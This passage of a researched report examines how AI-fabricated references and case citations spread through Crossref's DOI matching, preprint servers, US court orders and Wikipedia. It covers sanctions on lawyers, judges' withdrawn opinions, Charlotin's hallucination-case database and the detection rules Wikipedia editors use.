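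Web search helps, though less for new papers. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* tested three models with search, including GPT-5, on 931 real papers. The models gave the correct DOI in 75.5% of cases and no DOI in 16.0%, which leaves about 8.5% with a wrong or garbled DOI. They were right for 90% of highly cited papers and 52% of recent ones.

A low reported rate of invented references can leave out those whose DOIs lead to real papers. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I*, Hell, Vovk and colleagues (2026) checked 641 references from three mid-2025 AI tools. They classed 22 (3%) as invented and 408 (64%) as real papers with at least one wrong detail. They looked up each DOI first and treated whatever paper it led to as the one being cited, so an invented reference with another paper's DOI would count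 as a real paper with mistakes.

In 54 of the 408 references, the title, first author, year and journal all differed from the record, as would be expected if the DOI or link belonged to a different paper. If all 54 were invented, the share of invented references would be 12% instead of 3%. The true figure is probably in between, because some of the 54 may be real papers with the wrong DOI.

The best current tools may have largely solved the problem. In July 2026, Hell and colleagues used ChatGPT Pro 5.5 to repeat the search for one of their eight projects, and all 40 references they checked were correct in every detail. They attribute this mainly to better searching and more computation per answer. But this was a small test, and better models don't correct the wrong DOIs already in print.

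### How a real paper gets a false citation

Google Scholar credited Guillaume Cabanac with a citation for the garbled reference in a dental journal, even though the reference named *Nature* as the journal and its DOI did not lead to his preprint. A database that relied on the DOI would have credited a different paper, or none if the DOI was unregistered.

The authors could replace the garbled reference with a real work, the preprint that the dental journal's correction now cites. Naddaf and Quill quote one of them, Brett Duane, calling the reference "a corrupted citation" that did not affect the paper's conclusions. When a model has invented the whole work, any match a database finds is false.

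Crossref matches references on a large scale. A publisher that registers an article can send its reference list too, and software then tries to link each reference to DOI. Crossref's *What happens to submitted references* (2024) describes the possible results, from which one can work out what would happen to an invented reference:

| What the publisher sends | What Crossref does |
|---|---|
| A DOI that belongs to an unrelated paper | Records a citation of that paper |
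| A DOI that nobody has registered | Apparently returns an error saying it can't find the DOI |
| No DOI, but details that fit one real work | Records a citation of that work |
| No DOI, and details that fit nothing | Stores the reference and tries again periodically |

Crossref says that including a DOI that exists in its system is a "100% guarantee" of a citation link. So if a publisher submits one of the DOIs that GPT-4o attached to the wrong title, the unrelated paper should gain a citation, whatever else the reference contains. The error in the second row could alert the publisher to an invented DOI. But the publisher gets it when registering the article, usually around the time of publication, and a real DOI from another agency might also cause it.

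If a reference has no DOI, the software compares its other details, and it does not always need a title. One of Crossref's examples matches on the journal, author, volume, first page and year alone. But a wrong page number can prevent a match. A reference to a real article on pages 2985–2993 does not match if it gives the pages as 1–9, but it does match if it gives no pages. Since models often make up page numbers, many invented references should fail to match.

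Wrong page numbers have also created false citations. Crossref's *Improving our reference matching strategy to reduce incorrect citation links* reports about 150,000 incorrect links to works published by Springer Nature. The references gave "1" as the first page, but the cited works have article numbers instead of page numbers. About a quarter of the errors came from publishers' data and the rest from Crossref's matching. Crossref changed the software on January 29, 2026, but has not yet corrected the older links, which shows that a false citation can outlast the fault that caused it. The incorrect links are a tiny share of nearly 2 billion links, and Crossref does not attribute them to language models.

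No study has measured how often databases credit real papers with references that a model invented. Crossref's *Reference matching for real this time* describes an older test in which 98 to 99% of the links made by Crossref's methods were correct. But the test used references to real works, so it doesn't measure how often those methods would match an invented reference to a real paper.

The closest evidence comes from Naser, who gave each model-written reference a score out of 100 for its resemblance to a real work:

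score = 60T + 20A + 20Y

T is the number of words the two titles share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two titles combined. A measures how much the author lists overlap, and Y whether the years agree. Naser treated 80 or more as a confirmed match and 65 to 79 as a probable one. If a reference has the right authors and year but only half the title words match, it scores 30 + 20 + 20 = 70, a probable match. If a model invents a new title for a well-known team, the reference could easily reach that score.

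Naser then had another model search the web for 75 references from the confirmed matches and 75 from the probable ones. It verified all of the confirmed matches and 71 of the probable ones, so about one in twenty probable matches may have linked a real paper to a reference that did not describe it. The sample is small, and a language model did the checking.

A reference can have a correct DOI and still name the wrong authors. In one misattributed reference that *Testing Our Foundations* found, the title, conference and DOI were all correct. A database that matches references by DOI will credit the right paper, but one that matches them by author name may not. Research Information's *The fake citation landscape* reports that researchers are receiving alerts about citations of papers they did not write.

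### What Crossref does with failed lookups and error reports

Crossref already gives publishers a record of failed lookups, which PyPI does not give package maintainers. Crossref's *Resolution report* describes a report on each prefix, with the share of failed lookups and a comparison with other members. The accompanying list of failed DOIs carries less risk than a list of failed package names, because it goes to the only organisation that could register those DOIs. Crossref's *Working with your resolution report* warns members that not everything on the list is a published DOI.

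Readers can also report a failed DOI through a form on the error page. Crossref sends these reports daily to the member that holds the prefix. Crossref's *DOI error report* estimates that about two-thirds of them concern real problems. Often the publisher has printed a DOI without registering it. If the publisher registers it later, Crossref notifies the reader who reported it.

This system handles invented DOIs badly, because the report goes to the publisher whose prefix the model copied. A reader who reported the invented *Annual Review* DOI would alert the holder of 10.1146, but the journal that printed the reference might not be told. Crossref advises members who receive reports about DOIs they never published to search the web for the source. Crossref often finds the mistake in user-written content such as Wikipedia. The search is easier if the report includes the address of the page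 where the reader found the DOI, but the publisher has little to gain from correcting someone else's reference list.

DOIs that lead to the wrong paper are worse because the lookup succeeds. The 21 DOIs in Linardon and colleagues' study that led to unrelated articles would not have appeared on any list of failures or brought up the error form.

According to Crossref's *DOI Error Reports* (2026), a configuration change stopped its error report emails from May 11 to June 10, 2026, although Crossref kept the reports. Real DOIs sometimes fail to resolve too. On March 17, a surge in traffic stopped Crossref DOIs from resolving for several hours, according to Crossref (2026).

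DataCite, another registration agency, also relies on its members to describe works accurately. Crossref's *Why metadata matters for research integrity* introduces a guide that the two agencies wrote together, and describes members' records as an "evidence trail" for research. These records help a reader compare a reference with the work its DOI belongs to, but they cannot guarantee that the work is honest.

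### A fake paper can have a valid DOI

Anyone who gets a fake paper onto a preprint server can usually obtain a DOI for it, because servers such as SSRN register DOIs for the preprints they host. Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* describes one such paper. Data scientist Elle O'Brien was looking at who had cited her work when she found an SSRN paper that seemed to be a rewritten version of one of her own preprints. Its six authors did not exist, though three were listed with the same affiliations as O'Brien and her co-authors.

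Many of the paper's references had nothing to do with its subject. O'Brien's co-author Grischa Liebel investigated the researcher who gained most from them and found 15 fake SSRN papers citing one of that researcher's conference papers. SSRN had removed 11 of the fakes for plagiarism and removed the other four after Retraction Watch asked about them. The researcher denies any involvement and says he reported the papers himself. Liebel and another co-author point out that someone could use the same method to discredit a rival.

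The connection with language models is weak. Liebel wrote that the text read as if someone had asked ChatGPT to rephrase the original, but that is an impression based on style. Nobody knows who uploaded the papers or how they were written. The conference paper that the fakes promoted was real, so the scheme did not depend on a model inventing a reference.

Someone could get around the rule that protects invented DOIs by writing a paper called "Education governance and datafication", the title that models keep attributing to Ben Williamson, and posting it on a preprint server. The paper would get a new DOI instead of an invented one, but a search for the title would find an actual document. If the details were close enough, Crossref's periodic retries might link older, unmatched references to it. Nobody in the SSRN case is known to have tried this.

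## How far do invented cases travel through the courts?

In the best-documented examples, material invented by a language model got as far as orders signed by trial judges before lawyers or higher courts caught it. There is little sign that it influenced later decisions. Only a court can issue a decision, so nobody can register an invented case the way they can get a valid DOI for a fake paper from a preprint server. But a judge can copy the invented case into an order, which is a genuine document that legal databases hold.

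### How lawyers check a case

American lawyers support their arguments with earlier decisions, called *authorities*, which they cite by volume and page. A full check of such a citation has three steps:

1. Retrieve the decision by its citation and compare the names, court and year.
2. Read it to make sure that it contains the quotation and supports the argument.
3. Look it up in a *citator*, such as Shepard's on Lexis or KeyCite on Westlaw, which lists later decisions that cite it and warns if a higher court has overturned it.

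An invented case fails at the first step, but a real case with an invented quotation fails only at the second, which takes the most time. The citator doesn't help with quotations, because it tracks how later courts treated a decision, not how a lawyer described it.

Westlaw, Lexis and the printed reporters get their cases from the courts. No court issued *Varghese*, the decision that ChatGPT invented for the lawyer Steven Schwartz, so the publishers had no opinion to add, and they wouldn't have one no matter how many lawyers cited it.

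### From a lawyer's brief to a judge's order

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the lawsuit in which Schwartz cited *Varghese*, the invented cases got no further than the lawyers' filings. Judge Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty. He based his finding of bad faith partly on the lawyers' false statements to the court, according to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data.

Two years later, invented cases almost ended up in a court order in California. A federal court had appointed a *special master*, someone who manages part of a case on a judge's behalf, in an insurance dispute. Two law firms shared the work for the plaintiff. According to the special master's order, from the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025), a lawyer at one firm used several AI tools to outline a brief and sent the outline to the other firm, whose lawyers put its research into the brief. Apparently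 nobody at either firm checked the citations, perhaps because each firm assumed the other had.

The special master, Wilner, found the cited decisions persuasive, or at least intriguing, and looked them up to learn more. He discovered that they did not exist. The ABA Journal, the American Bar Association's magazine, quotes him as saying that this almost led to "including those bogus materials in a judicial order". If he had accepted the brief's description of the cases, he would have had no reason to look them up.

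Mealey's *Special Master Imposes $31,100 In Costs After Attorneys’ AI Briefing Errors* (2025) reports nine wrong citations in a ten-page brief. Wilner, the special master, threw out the brief, refused the plaintiff's request for evidence, and ordered the law firms to pay $26,100 towards his fees and $5,000 towards the other side's costs.

In Georgia, a trial judge signed an order that relied on invented cases. A woman had asked the court to reopen her divorce, arguing that she had not received proper notice of it. Her husband's lawyer opposed the request with citations to fictitious cases, and the court copied two of them into its order denying the request (Freed, 2025, *Georgia court confronts lawyers’ apparent use of AI*).

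The invented cases came to light when the wife appealed the trial court's order. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Court of Appeals of Georgia cancelled the order, told the trial court to hold a new hearing, and penalised the husband's lawyer. A trial court's order does not bind other courts, so the invented cases could not have become precedent this way. But the order decided the wife's case, and it would probably have stood if she had not appealed.

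### The New Jersey opinion

On June 30, 2025, the same day the Georgia appeal court ruled, Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, issued an opinion in a lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. Shareholders accused the company of misleading them about a drug's chances of approval. Neals refused CorMedix's request to dismiss the case.

On July 22, CorMedix's lawyer, Andrew Lichtman, sent Neals a letter listing errors in the opinion. ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* gives the details. The opinion misdescribed three decisions:

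| Decision | According to Neals's opinion | According to Lichtman's letter |
|---|---|---|
| *Dang v. Amarin* (New Jersey, 2024) | The court applied the "core operations doctrine", under which it can assume that a company knows about problems with its main products | The court rejected the shareholders' arguments under that doctrine and dismissed their complaint |
| *In re Intelligroup* (New Jersey, 2007) | Executives made misleading statements by signing certifications despite knowing of serious failures | The court dismissed the suit and did not infer knowledge from the certifications |
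| *Stichting Pensioenfonds v. Verizon* (New York, 2021) | Access to internal emails and memos was evidence of *scienter*, meaning knowledge or intent to deceive | The decision is probably one from New Jersey in 2025, which dismissed the case and did not discuss emails or memos |

The opinion also attributed at least five phrases to decisions that did not contain them, such as "classic evidence of scienter" and "The absence of insider trading is not dispositive." It attributed two more invented quotations to CorMedix. In one, the chief executive announced that the company had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing", which would have been damaging in a case about whether the company had misled people about manufacturing.

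The opinion presented all three misdescribed decisions as wins for shareholders, when each had gone against them. This is what one would expect if somebody had asked a chatbot for authorities that supported refusing to dismiss the case.

Only the *Verizon* citation could count as a fabricated identifier, because the opinion gave it a court and year that match no known decision. *Dang* and *Intelligroup* are real cases that anyone would have found by looking up their citations, so checking only whether the cited cases exist would have missed most of the opinion's errors.

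#### A real citation to an unreliable opinion

By the time Lichtman wrote, lawyers in another case had already cited Neals's opinion. They represented shareholders suing a different drug company, Outlook Therapeutics, in the same court. They cited the opinion as *supplemental authority*, a new ruling that a party brings to a judge's attention after the main arguments are in. According to a Bloomberg report quoted in Techdirt's *Judge Pulls Opinion Full Of AI-Style Hallucinations*, Outlook's lawyers responded that the opinion "contains pervasive and material inaccuracies". The shareholders' lawyers said they would withdraw the notice citing it.

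All of this took about three weeks. The shareholders' lawyers had cited a real opinion by Judge Neals, and the usual first check would have confirmed that it existed. To find the errors, they would also have had to read the decisions it cited. Lawyers seldom have a reason to check a judge's citations, so an invented quotation is more dangerous in an opinion than in a brief.

Neals withdrew the opinion on July 23. In a short order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge Withdraws Opinion* (2025), he described it as "entered in error" and told the clerk to remove it from the *docket*, the court's list of everything filed in a case. Neals (2025) issued a replacement on August 19 and again refused to dismiss the lawsuit, so the errors did not change the result for CorMedix, though they could have affected Outlook.

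#### The judge's explanation

Neals explained the errors only after Senator Charles Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked about them. In a letter of October 20, Neals (2025) wrote that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission. His chambers prohibited this, but he had told staff only verbally. Drafts normally went through several reviews and a citation-checking tool, but somebody put this one on the docket by mistake before those checks.

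Neals wrote that he had removed the opinion so that nobody, including people without lawyers, would cite it. Grassley (2025) objected that removing it hid the history of the case, and wrongly complained that the replacement opinion never mentioned the earlier one. In a footnote on page 10 of the replacement, the court acknowledges that it "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion" but does not indicate what was wrong with the draft, so a lawyer who had already relied on it would not learn which statements to distrust.

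### The Mississippi order

A similar mistake happened in Mississippi on July 20, 2025, in Judge Henry Wingate's order temporarily blocking a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*, the order named parties who were not in the case, misquoted the law, and referred to four people who did not appear in the case. The committee's list includes no invented decisions, so the order shows that a model's inventions can get past a judge but is not evidence about fabricated case citations.

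The state's lawyers pointed out the mistakes, and Wingate replaced the order on July 23. He first called the errors "clerical" and refused to explain further. In October, Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order, and that an early draft had gone on the docket without review.

### What survives a withdrawal

The text of both rulings survived after the judges removed them. Lichtman had attached the New Jersey opinion to his letter, a separate docket entry, and Neals's order covered only the opinion and the order that came with it. The Mississippi order survives as an exhibit to a later motion. Both clerks' offices also keep copies, as federal rules require. Any database that had copied the originals in July 2025 would have had to delete or label its copies separately.

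The best evidence about legal databases comes from *Mata*. Judge Castel discussed the invented cases by name and attached the chatbot's text of *Varghese* to his decision, with a watermark warning readers not to cite it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis nonetheless loaded the full text of *Varghese* as part of the decision and turned its citations to other fake cases into links. Within a few days, both companies had replaced the text with an image of it and added a warning. People can still read the fake opinion, but a search for words in it should no longer find it.

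Westlaw and Lexis now put a notice at the top of decisions that discuss suspected AI fabrications. They leave the invented citations in the text, since the text is an official record, but try not to link them to anything. Both have occasionally linked an invented citation to a real case with the same volume and page number, much as an invented DOI can lead to an unrelated paper. In June 2026 Lexis was introducing a system to prevent such links and planned to explain what was wrong with each suspect citation.

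These measures seem to work, at least for the most famous example. By June 2026, other courts had cited *Mata* 289 times according to Shepard's and 265 times according to KeyCite. Only one other court had cited *Varghese*, in a decision that disciplined a lawyer and warned about invented cases. The non-existent article "Education governance and datafication", attributed to Ben Williamson, has received far more citations from people who thought it was real.

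*Varghese* is an unusually easy case, though, because so many lawyers know it is fake. The citators' figures cover court decisions but not lawyers' briefs. Westlaw and Lexis add the warnings themselves, so a copy of the decision on a free website may not have them.

It is unclear whether AI tools repeat withdrawn opinions or the invented cases that courts list in their orders. A tool that searches court documents could retrieve the copy of Neals's opinion and present its account of *Dang* as correct. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools that retrieve real documents still gave false information in 17% to 33% of answers. That figure covers errors in general and does not measure how often the tools used material that a court had withdrawn.

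The source of an invented case can be hard to establish. In autumn 2026, a lawyer for Britain's Crown Prosecution Service cited a non-existent precedent in the High Court. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026), a post on an Irish blog, quotes a *Guardian* report that the case came from an AI-generated answer to an internet search. The AI may have invented the case or taken it from a page that already mentioned it. Establishing which would require a record of the pages it retrieved.

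### What Charlotin's database counts

Most of the available numbers come from Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris who began collecting these cases in April 2025. His AI Hallucination Cases database had 2,334 entries by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). He finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and labels details.

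Each entry is a decision in which a court or tribunal discusses the use of AI in more than a passing remark. Charlotin generally includes a decision only if the court found, or implied, that someone had relied on invented material. An accusation by the other side is normally not enough, though he makes exceptions. He distinguishes invented cases from false quotations and misdescribed real cases. The total is therefore larger than the number of decisions about fabricated citations, and it includes warnings as well as punishments.

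The database can't show what share of court filings contain invented cases, because nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many inventions went unnoticed. Its coverage also depends on which courts publish their decisions, and Charlotin told Robert that it is strongest in the United States, where court records are easier to get. In Britain, Lee had counted 100 suspected and confirmed cases by late October (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026). The American federal courts keep no national count, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025).

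UNC Law Library's figures from early June 2026 allow a rough comparison of three sources for the United States:

| Source | Federal | State or territorial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlotin's database | About 720 | About 340 | 1,058 |
| Lexis, decisions with a warning | 673 | 216 | 889 |
| Westlaw, decisions with a warning | 645 | 152 | 797 |

The three counts are close for federal courts, but Westlaw had labelled fewer than half as many state decisions as Charlotin had found. The databases may not hold the remaining state decisions, or they may hold them without a warning. A missing warning would matter more, because a reader could then find an invented case in an official decision with no notice from the publisher.

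#### Are the numbers falling?

Charlotin's count for 2026 fell from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By November 23, he had counted 117 for the fourth. He attributes the decline mainly to better AI models and tools, and told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered".

The decline may be smaller than it looks, because decisions often take months to reach the database. At the end of December 2025, the database had about 712 entries, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Subtracting the 1,390 cases from 2026 from the current total leaves 944 from earlier years, so Charlotin has added about 230 older decisions since December, an increase of a third. An increase of only 23% would bring the third quarter of 2026 up to the first quarter's current figure.

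Court decisions also lag behind the filings they discuss. A brief filed in the spring may lead to a ruling in the autumn, so even a complete count for the third quarter would partly reflect how lawyers used AI several months earlier.

### Opposing lawyers and citation checks

Opposing lawyers caught the errors in the New Jersey opinion, the Outlook case and the Mississippi order. Unlike most readers of a scholarly article, they have both a strong reason to check citations, since discrediting the other side's authorities can win the case, and the skills and subscriptions to do it.

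This defence is weakest when one side has no lawyer. In a speech the Senate Judiciary Committee published as *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, Grassley pointed out that the parties in New Jersey and Mississippi could afford to challenge a judge's mistakes. If the same thing had happened to a poor person or someone without a lawyer, he feared, "the truth may never have come to light".

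Checking citations also takes time and money, even when it catches a fake. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, an Alabama case from July 2025, the judge noted that the other side pays to expose the fake, the court spends time on hearings, and the underlying dispute is delayed. Courts sometimes make the offender pay. A Florida lawyer who kept filing invented citations after a warning had to cover $85,567 of his opponents' legal fees.

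Citation-checking tools would probably have caught an invented case in either judge's draft, but neither draft was checked. The tools are less certain to catch a draft that gives the opposite outcome for a real case. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft and staff to attach a Westlaw printout of each case it cites. Staff cannot print a case that does not exist, so the printout rule should stop all invented cases if they follow it, but it will stop false quotations only if somebody reads the printouts.

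A lawyer can't avoid the problem by buying a legal AI product. In *United States v. Farris*, an appeal decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel. The judges wrote that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal companies. Vaquill counted roughly 30 to 40 American entries in Charlotin's database in which a lawyer had used a legal AI product. Nobody can say whether these products are safer than ChatGPT, because the courts identified a tool in only about a fifth of the lawyers' cases and the number of lawyers using each tool is unknown.

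### Sanctions

Punishments are usually modest. In October 2026 Charlotin's database had 587 American entries involving lawyers, and Vaquill found a payment in 158 of them. The median payment was $3,000 and the largest was $110,204. In 116 of the entries, courts had imposed a professional sanction, such as a suspension or a referral for discipline.

Sanctions didn't prevent a steep rise in cases. The number of American entries involving lawyers went from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in about the first nine months of 2026, although the *Mata* penalty was famous throughout this period. But lawyers began using AI much more during these years, so there might have been even more cases without the penalties.

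Some lawyers repeat the mistake while trying to explain or correct it. In one New York case, a lawyer who had to explain an earlier error to the judge submitted a response containing a false quotation from *Mata* itself. Masnick (2026) reports that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, replaced a brief that cited fake cases with a corrected version that cited more of them. Anyone who uses the same tool to fix its own errors without looking up the results risks the same outcome.

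People without lawyers account for 885 of the 1,492 American entries. They cannot be professionally disciplined, but courts can fine them or ignore their arguments. In Canada, Munchang Choi, who was representing himself, cited an invented decision, *Fontaine v Canada*, in 2025, although a court had already caught him using fabricated citations in an earlier case. The court removed his filing, ordered him to pay 500 Canadian dollars, and later barred him from starting new cases without permission.

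Judges increasingly base the penalty for citing an invented case on how the lawyer responds to the error. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), an appeal court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), another appeal court fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It told lawyers to report such errors immediately and disclose their source. Adjusting the penalty in this way gives lawyers a reason to report an invented case before it can appear in a court order, which a fixed penalty would not.

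A legal claim can remain in a filing after the invented case behind it is deleted. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case, lawyers removed invented cases from a filing but left in the statements of law that the cases had supposedly supported. The judge called this a cover-up. Without the citation, a reader is less likely to discover where the claim came from.

### Certification rules and court policies

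When lawyers sign a filing in federal court, they certify under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that existing law, or a reasonable argument for changing it, supports the filing. A judge can punish anyone who breaks the rule. Some courts now have more specific requirements. Judge Cronan in New York requires lawyers to disclose any AI use and certify that they have personally checked the filing. In May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court began requiring filings to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited".

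Florida's wording is more useful for this problem because it covers any invented case, whether or not the lawyer admits to using AI or knows where the case came from. It applies to accuracy as well as existence, so it would cover errors like those in the New Jersey opinion.

There is little evidence that certification works. Choi's court already required a declaration from anyone who used AI, and he didn't provide one. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeal court, considered a certification rule for all cases and decided against it. In *Lnu*, the Ninth Circuit imposed a two-year certification requirement only on the firm involved. Busy lawyers who don't check citations may sign a certificate without reading it, but an explicit promise makes it harder for them to plead ignorance afterwards. As late as July 2025, a lawyer in an Illinois bankruptcy case argued that he had not known ChatGPT could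 invent cases, and the judge imposed a $5,500 sanction.

Rules for lawyers do not cover a judge's staff. On July 31, 2025, eight days after the withdrawals in New Jersey and Mississippi, the federal courts' administrative office sent interim guidance to all judges and their staff. The guidance recommends that they verify everything an AI produces and avoid delegating decisions to it, but lets individual courts set their own policies.

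Neals's experience suggests that a ban on AI is not enough, because his intern ignored one. He then put the ban in writing and strengthened the review of drafts. The stronger review is probably the more important change, since it can catch an invented quotation even when nobody admits to using AI.

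## What happens when fabricated references reach Wikipedia?

Anyone can add an invented reference to a Wikipedia article without approval, whereas an invented case becomes part of a court order only when a judge signs it. Volunteers remove invented references when they find them, and since August 2025 administrators have been able to delete some of the worst articles without the usual discussion. Nobody seems to have counted the invented references that remain. In 2026, editors who checked AI-written text complained mostly about references to real works that don't support the text, which are harder to spot than invented ones.

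### Who checks a new reference

People add references to a Wikipedia article by editing the page and writing a footnote, often with a *citation template*, a form with fields for the title, author, DOI and so on. On the English edition, readers normally see the change at once. Editors who follow the article may look at the change, and other volunteers review new articles, but neither group has to open the source.

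Wikipedia editors have to decide which additions to check closely. According to Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI* (2026), they traditionally judged contributors by whether their writing was coherent and showed familiarity with the subject. Sage Ross, a longtime editor who works for Wiki Education, a group that helps teachers use Wikipedia in their courses, argues that AI has made these signals unreliable. A chatbot can write a fluent paragraph with a full set of footnotes for someone who knows nothing about the subject.

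### How a reference spreads from Wikipedia

Wikipedia's licence lets anyone republish its articles, and many websites, called *mirrors*, do so. A mirror can keep an old version long after Wikipedia has changed the original. One holds a December 2025 copy of Wikipedia's guide for volunteers on signs of AI writing, although editors had reworded the guide by June 2026. An invented reference that a mirror has copied can therefore remain there after an editor deletes it from Wikipedia.

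People who translate a Wikipedia article usually copy its footnotes, including any fabricated references. Students and researchers may also copy these references into their papers. If Google Scholar then creates a stub record for one, an editor who later checks the footnote may take the record as evidence that the source exists.

Fabricated references probably spread fastest from Wikipedia through chatbots. Wiki Education reports that chatbots take up new Wikipedia edits quickly, which has made even obscure articles a target for people who want to promote something. IT之家's *维基百科联合创始人：AI幻觉依然严重，不会让AI直接参与内容编辑* (2026), citing the news agency AFP, reports that visits by AI companies' bots have increased while human visits have fallen by 8%, so fewer people may notice a bad footnote. Companies also train models on Wikipedia, but it is unclear whether a model has ever learned an invented reference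 there.

### Citogenesis

In 2011 the cartoonist Randall Munroe coined the word *citogenesis* for a loop that can turn a false claim into a sourced one. Someone adds an unsourced claim to Wikipedia, a journalist or author repeats it without naming Wikipedia, and a Wikipedia editor then cites the journalist or author as the source.

In 2008 Dylan Breves, an American student, edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that the animal was also called the "Brazilian aardvark". He had made the name up as a joke, which lasted about six years. British newspapers and a university press book later used the name, and the Wikipedia article eventually cited a newspaper for it.

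Breves's claim had no source at first, so any editor could have marked it "citation needed". A claim invented by a language model may already have a footnote when it is added, in which case editors have no obvious reason to mark it.

The usual test for citogenesis also works less well. Wikipedia keeps old versions of its articles, so an editor can check whether a claim appeared there before its supposed source came out. But a non-existent paper dated 1974 seems decades older than the article, so the editor has to look instead for any mention of the paper from before someone added it to Wikipedia.

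### Invented references that editors found

Some early cases were entire articles. 404 Media's *The Editors Protecting Wikipedia from AI Hoaxes* describes one about an Ottoman fortress that never existed, with neatly formatted references to works that didn't exist either. Xataka On's *Wikipedia Is Filling Up So Much With AI-Generated Content* mentions another on Leninist historiography. According to Wikipedia's volunteers, it listed Russian and Hungarian sources that a web search didn't find. English-speaking editors would have had trouble recognising the titles as false.

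Other inventions are much smaller. Someone added a sentence to an article about a pancake restaurant in Adelaide, describing a mention in ABC News coverage and citing a reference that did not exist. Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing uses the sentence as an example because it also exaggerates trivial press coverage, a typical fault of AI prose.

One of the guide's examples comes from an article on cognitive orthotics, which are devices and software that help people with brain injuries. The editor's AI tool had apparently turned "third source" into a link to PubMed article number 3, a 1975 chemistry paper about an enzyme. The editor then expanded the link into a full citation with the paper's real authors, journal and DOI, without noticing that the paper had nothing to do with brain injuries. The bad reference now looks more credible, and checking whether its identifiers exist won't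 reveal the error.

An irrelevant reference doesn't prove that a model was involved. Between 2018 and 2023, a design flaw in one of Wikipedia's editing tools led many people to accidentally cite PubMed articles with low ID numbers. In one case, a list of Disney television films cited a paper about rat livers.

The guide links to the faulty versions of these articles but does not record how long each reference stayed up. A study of page histories across Wikipedia could measure this, but the available evidence is anecdotal. Whitney Lew James, who teaches writing at the University of Notre Dame, found that some AI text in her students' work had already been in the Wikipedia articles they were editing, so earlier editors had missed it or left it in place.

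The guide also helps keep some fabricated references in circulation. It reprints two references that ChatGPT wrote about Ohm's law, as examples of DOIs that lead to unrelated papers. One credits C. L. Fortescue with an article in 1967, more than 30 years after his death. Mirrors have copied the guide, so both references now appear on several websites. Readers can see the warning beside them, but software that extracts only references may leave it out.

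### What an ISBN can reveal

Books are easier to check than articles in one respect. An ISBN, the number that identifies an edition of a book, ends in a check digit. For a 13-digit ISBN, software multiplies every second digit by three, adds everything up, and accepts the number only if

d₁ + 3d₂ + d₃ + 3d₄ + … + 3d₁₂ + d₁₃

is a multiple of ten. The guide quotes a ChatGPT passage that cites a textbook on electric circuits with the ISBN 9780470521571. The digits in odd positions add up to 29 and the others to 27, so the total is 29 + 3 × 27 = 110, and the number is valid. If any single digit were wrong, the total would no longer be a multiple of ten, and Wikipedia's citation template would display a warning.

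If a model chooses an ISBN's digits at random, the ISBN has a one in ten chance of passing the checksum. Three random ISBNs would all pass only once in a thousand times, so an article that cites several invented books with random ISBNs will probably show at least one warning. No warning appears if the model attaches a real book's ISBN to an invented title.

Some ISBNs are clearly invalid even without checksum calculations. A draft about an art movement called Caligomos cited a book with the ISBN 979-8-987654321-0, which has 14 digits instead of 13 and includes the sequence 987654321.

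A template can only detect badly formatted DOIs, so a person or a bot has to look up the correctly formatted ones. The guide treats several dead links to ordinary web pages in a new article as a strong sign of AI writing, particularly if no web archive has a copy of the pages.

*Edit filters* are rules that Wikipedia's software applies when someone saves a change. They can label the edit, block it or warn the editor. A filter can check for traces of text pasted from a chatbot, such as the placeholder code that ChatGPT sometimes leaves where a link should be, or the tag with its name that it adds to web addresses. The tag shows that ChatGPT supplied the link, but the editor may have written the text. This kind of filter will miss an invented reference that has none of these traces.

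### The speedy-deletion rule

Wikipedia's editors normally discuss for seven days whether to delete an article. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* reported in August 2025 that administrators could now skip this discussion for some AI-written pages. The rule, called G15, covers pages that only a language model could plausibly have written and that nobody seems to have reviewed.

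According to the December 2025 copy of the guide, the rule had three indicators, two of which concerned citations:

- The page contains text addressed to the person using the chatbot, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on…", an example given in *How Wikipedia is fighting AI slop content*.
- Its references do not exist. heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy* mentions non-existent books and studies.
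- Its citations make no sense, as when an article on computer science cites a paper about a beetle.

An invented reference is good evidence that nobody reviewed the text, because anyone who tried to open the source would have discovered the problem. One broken reference is weaker evidence, since people mistype numbers and links stop working. In October, 林 (2026) confirmed in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* that a high score from AI-detection software does not justify speedy deletion.

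In practice, G15 has a narrow use. A June 2026 copy of Wikipedia's information page on large language models describes G15's conditions as "fairly technical" and says they "seldom apply". There seem to be no published totals for G15 deletions, or for how many involved non-existent references. Deletion under G15 also removes the whole page, so it doesn't suit an otherwise good article with one invented reference. In that case, an editor removes the reference and whatever depended on it.

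### From checking each reference to removing everything

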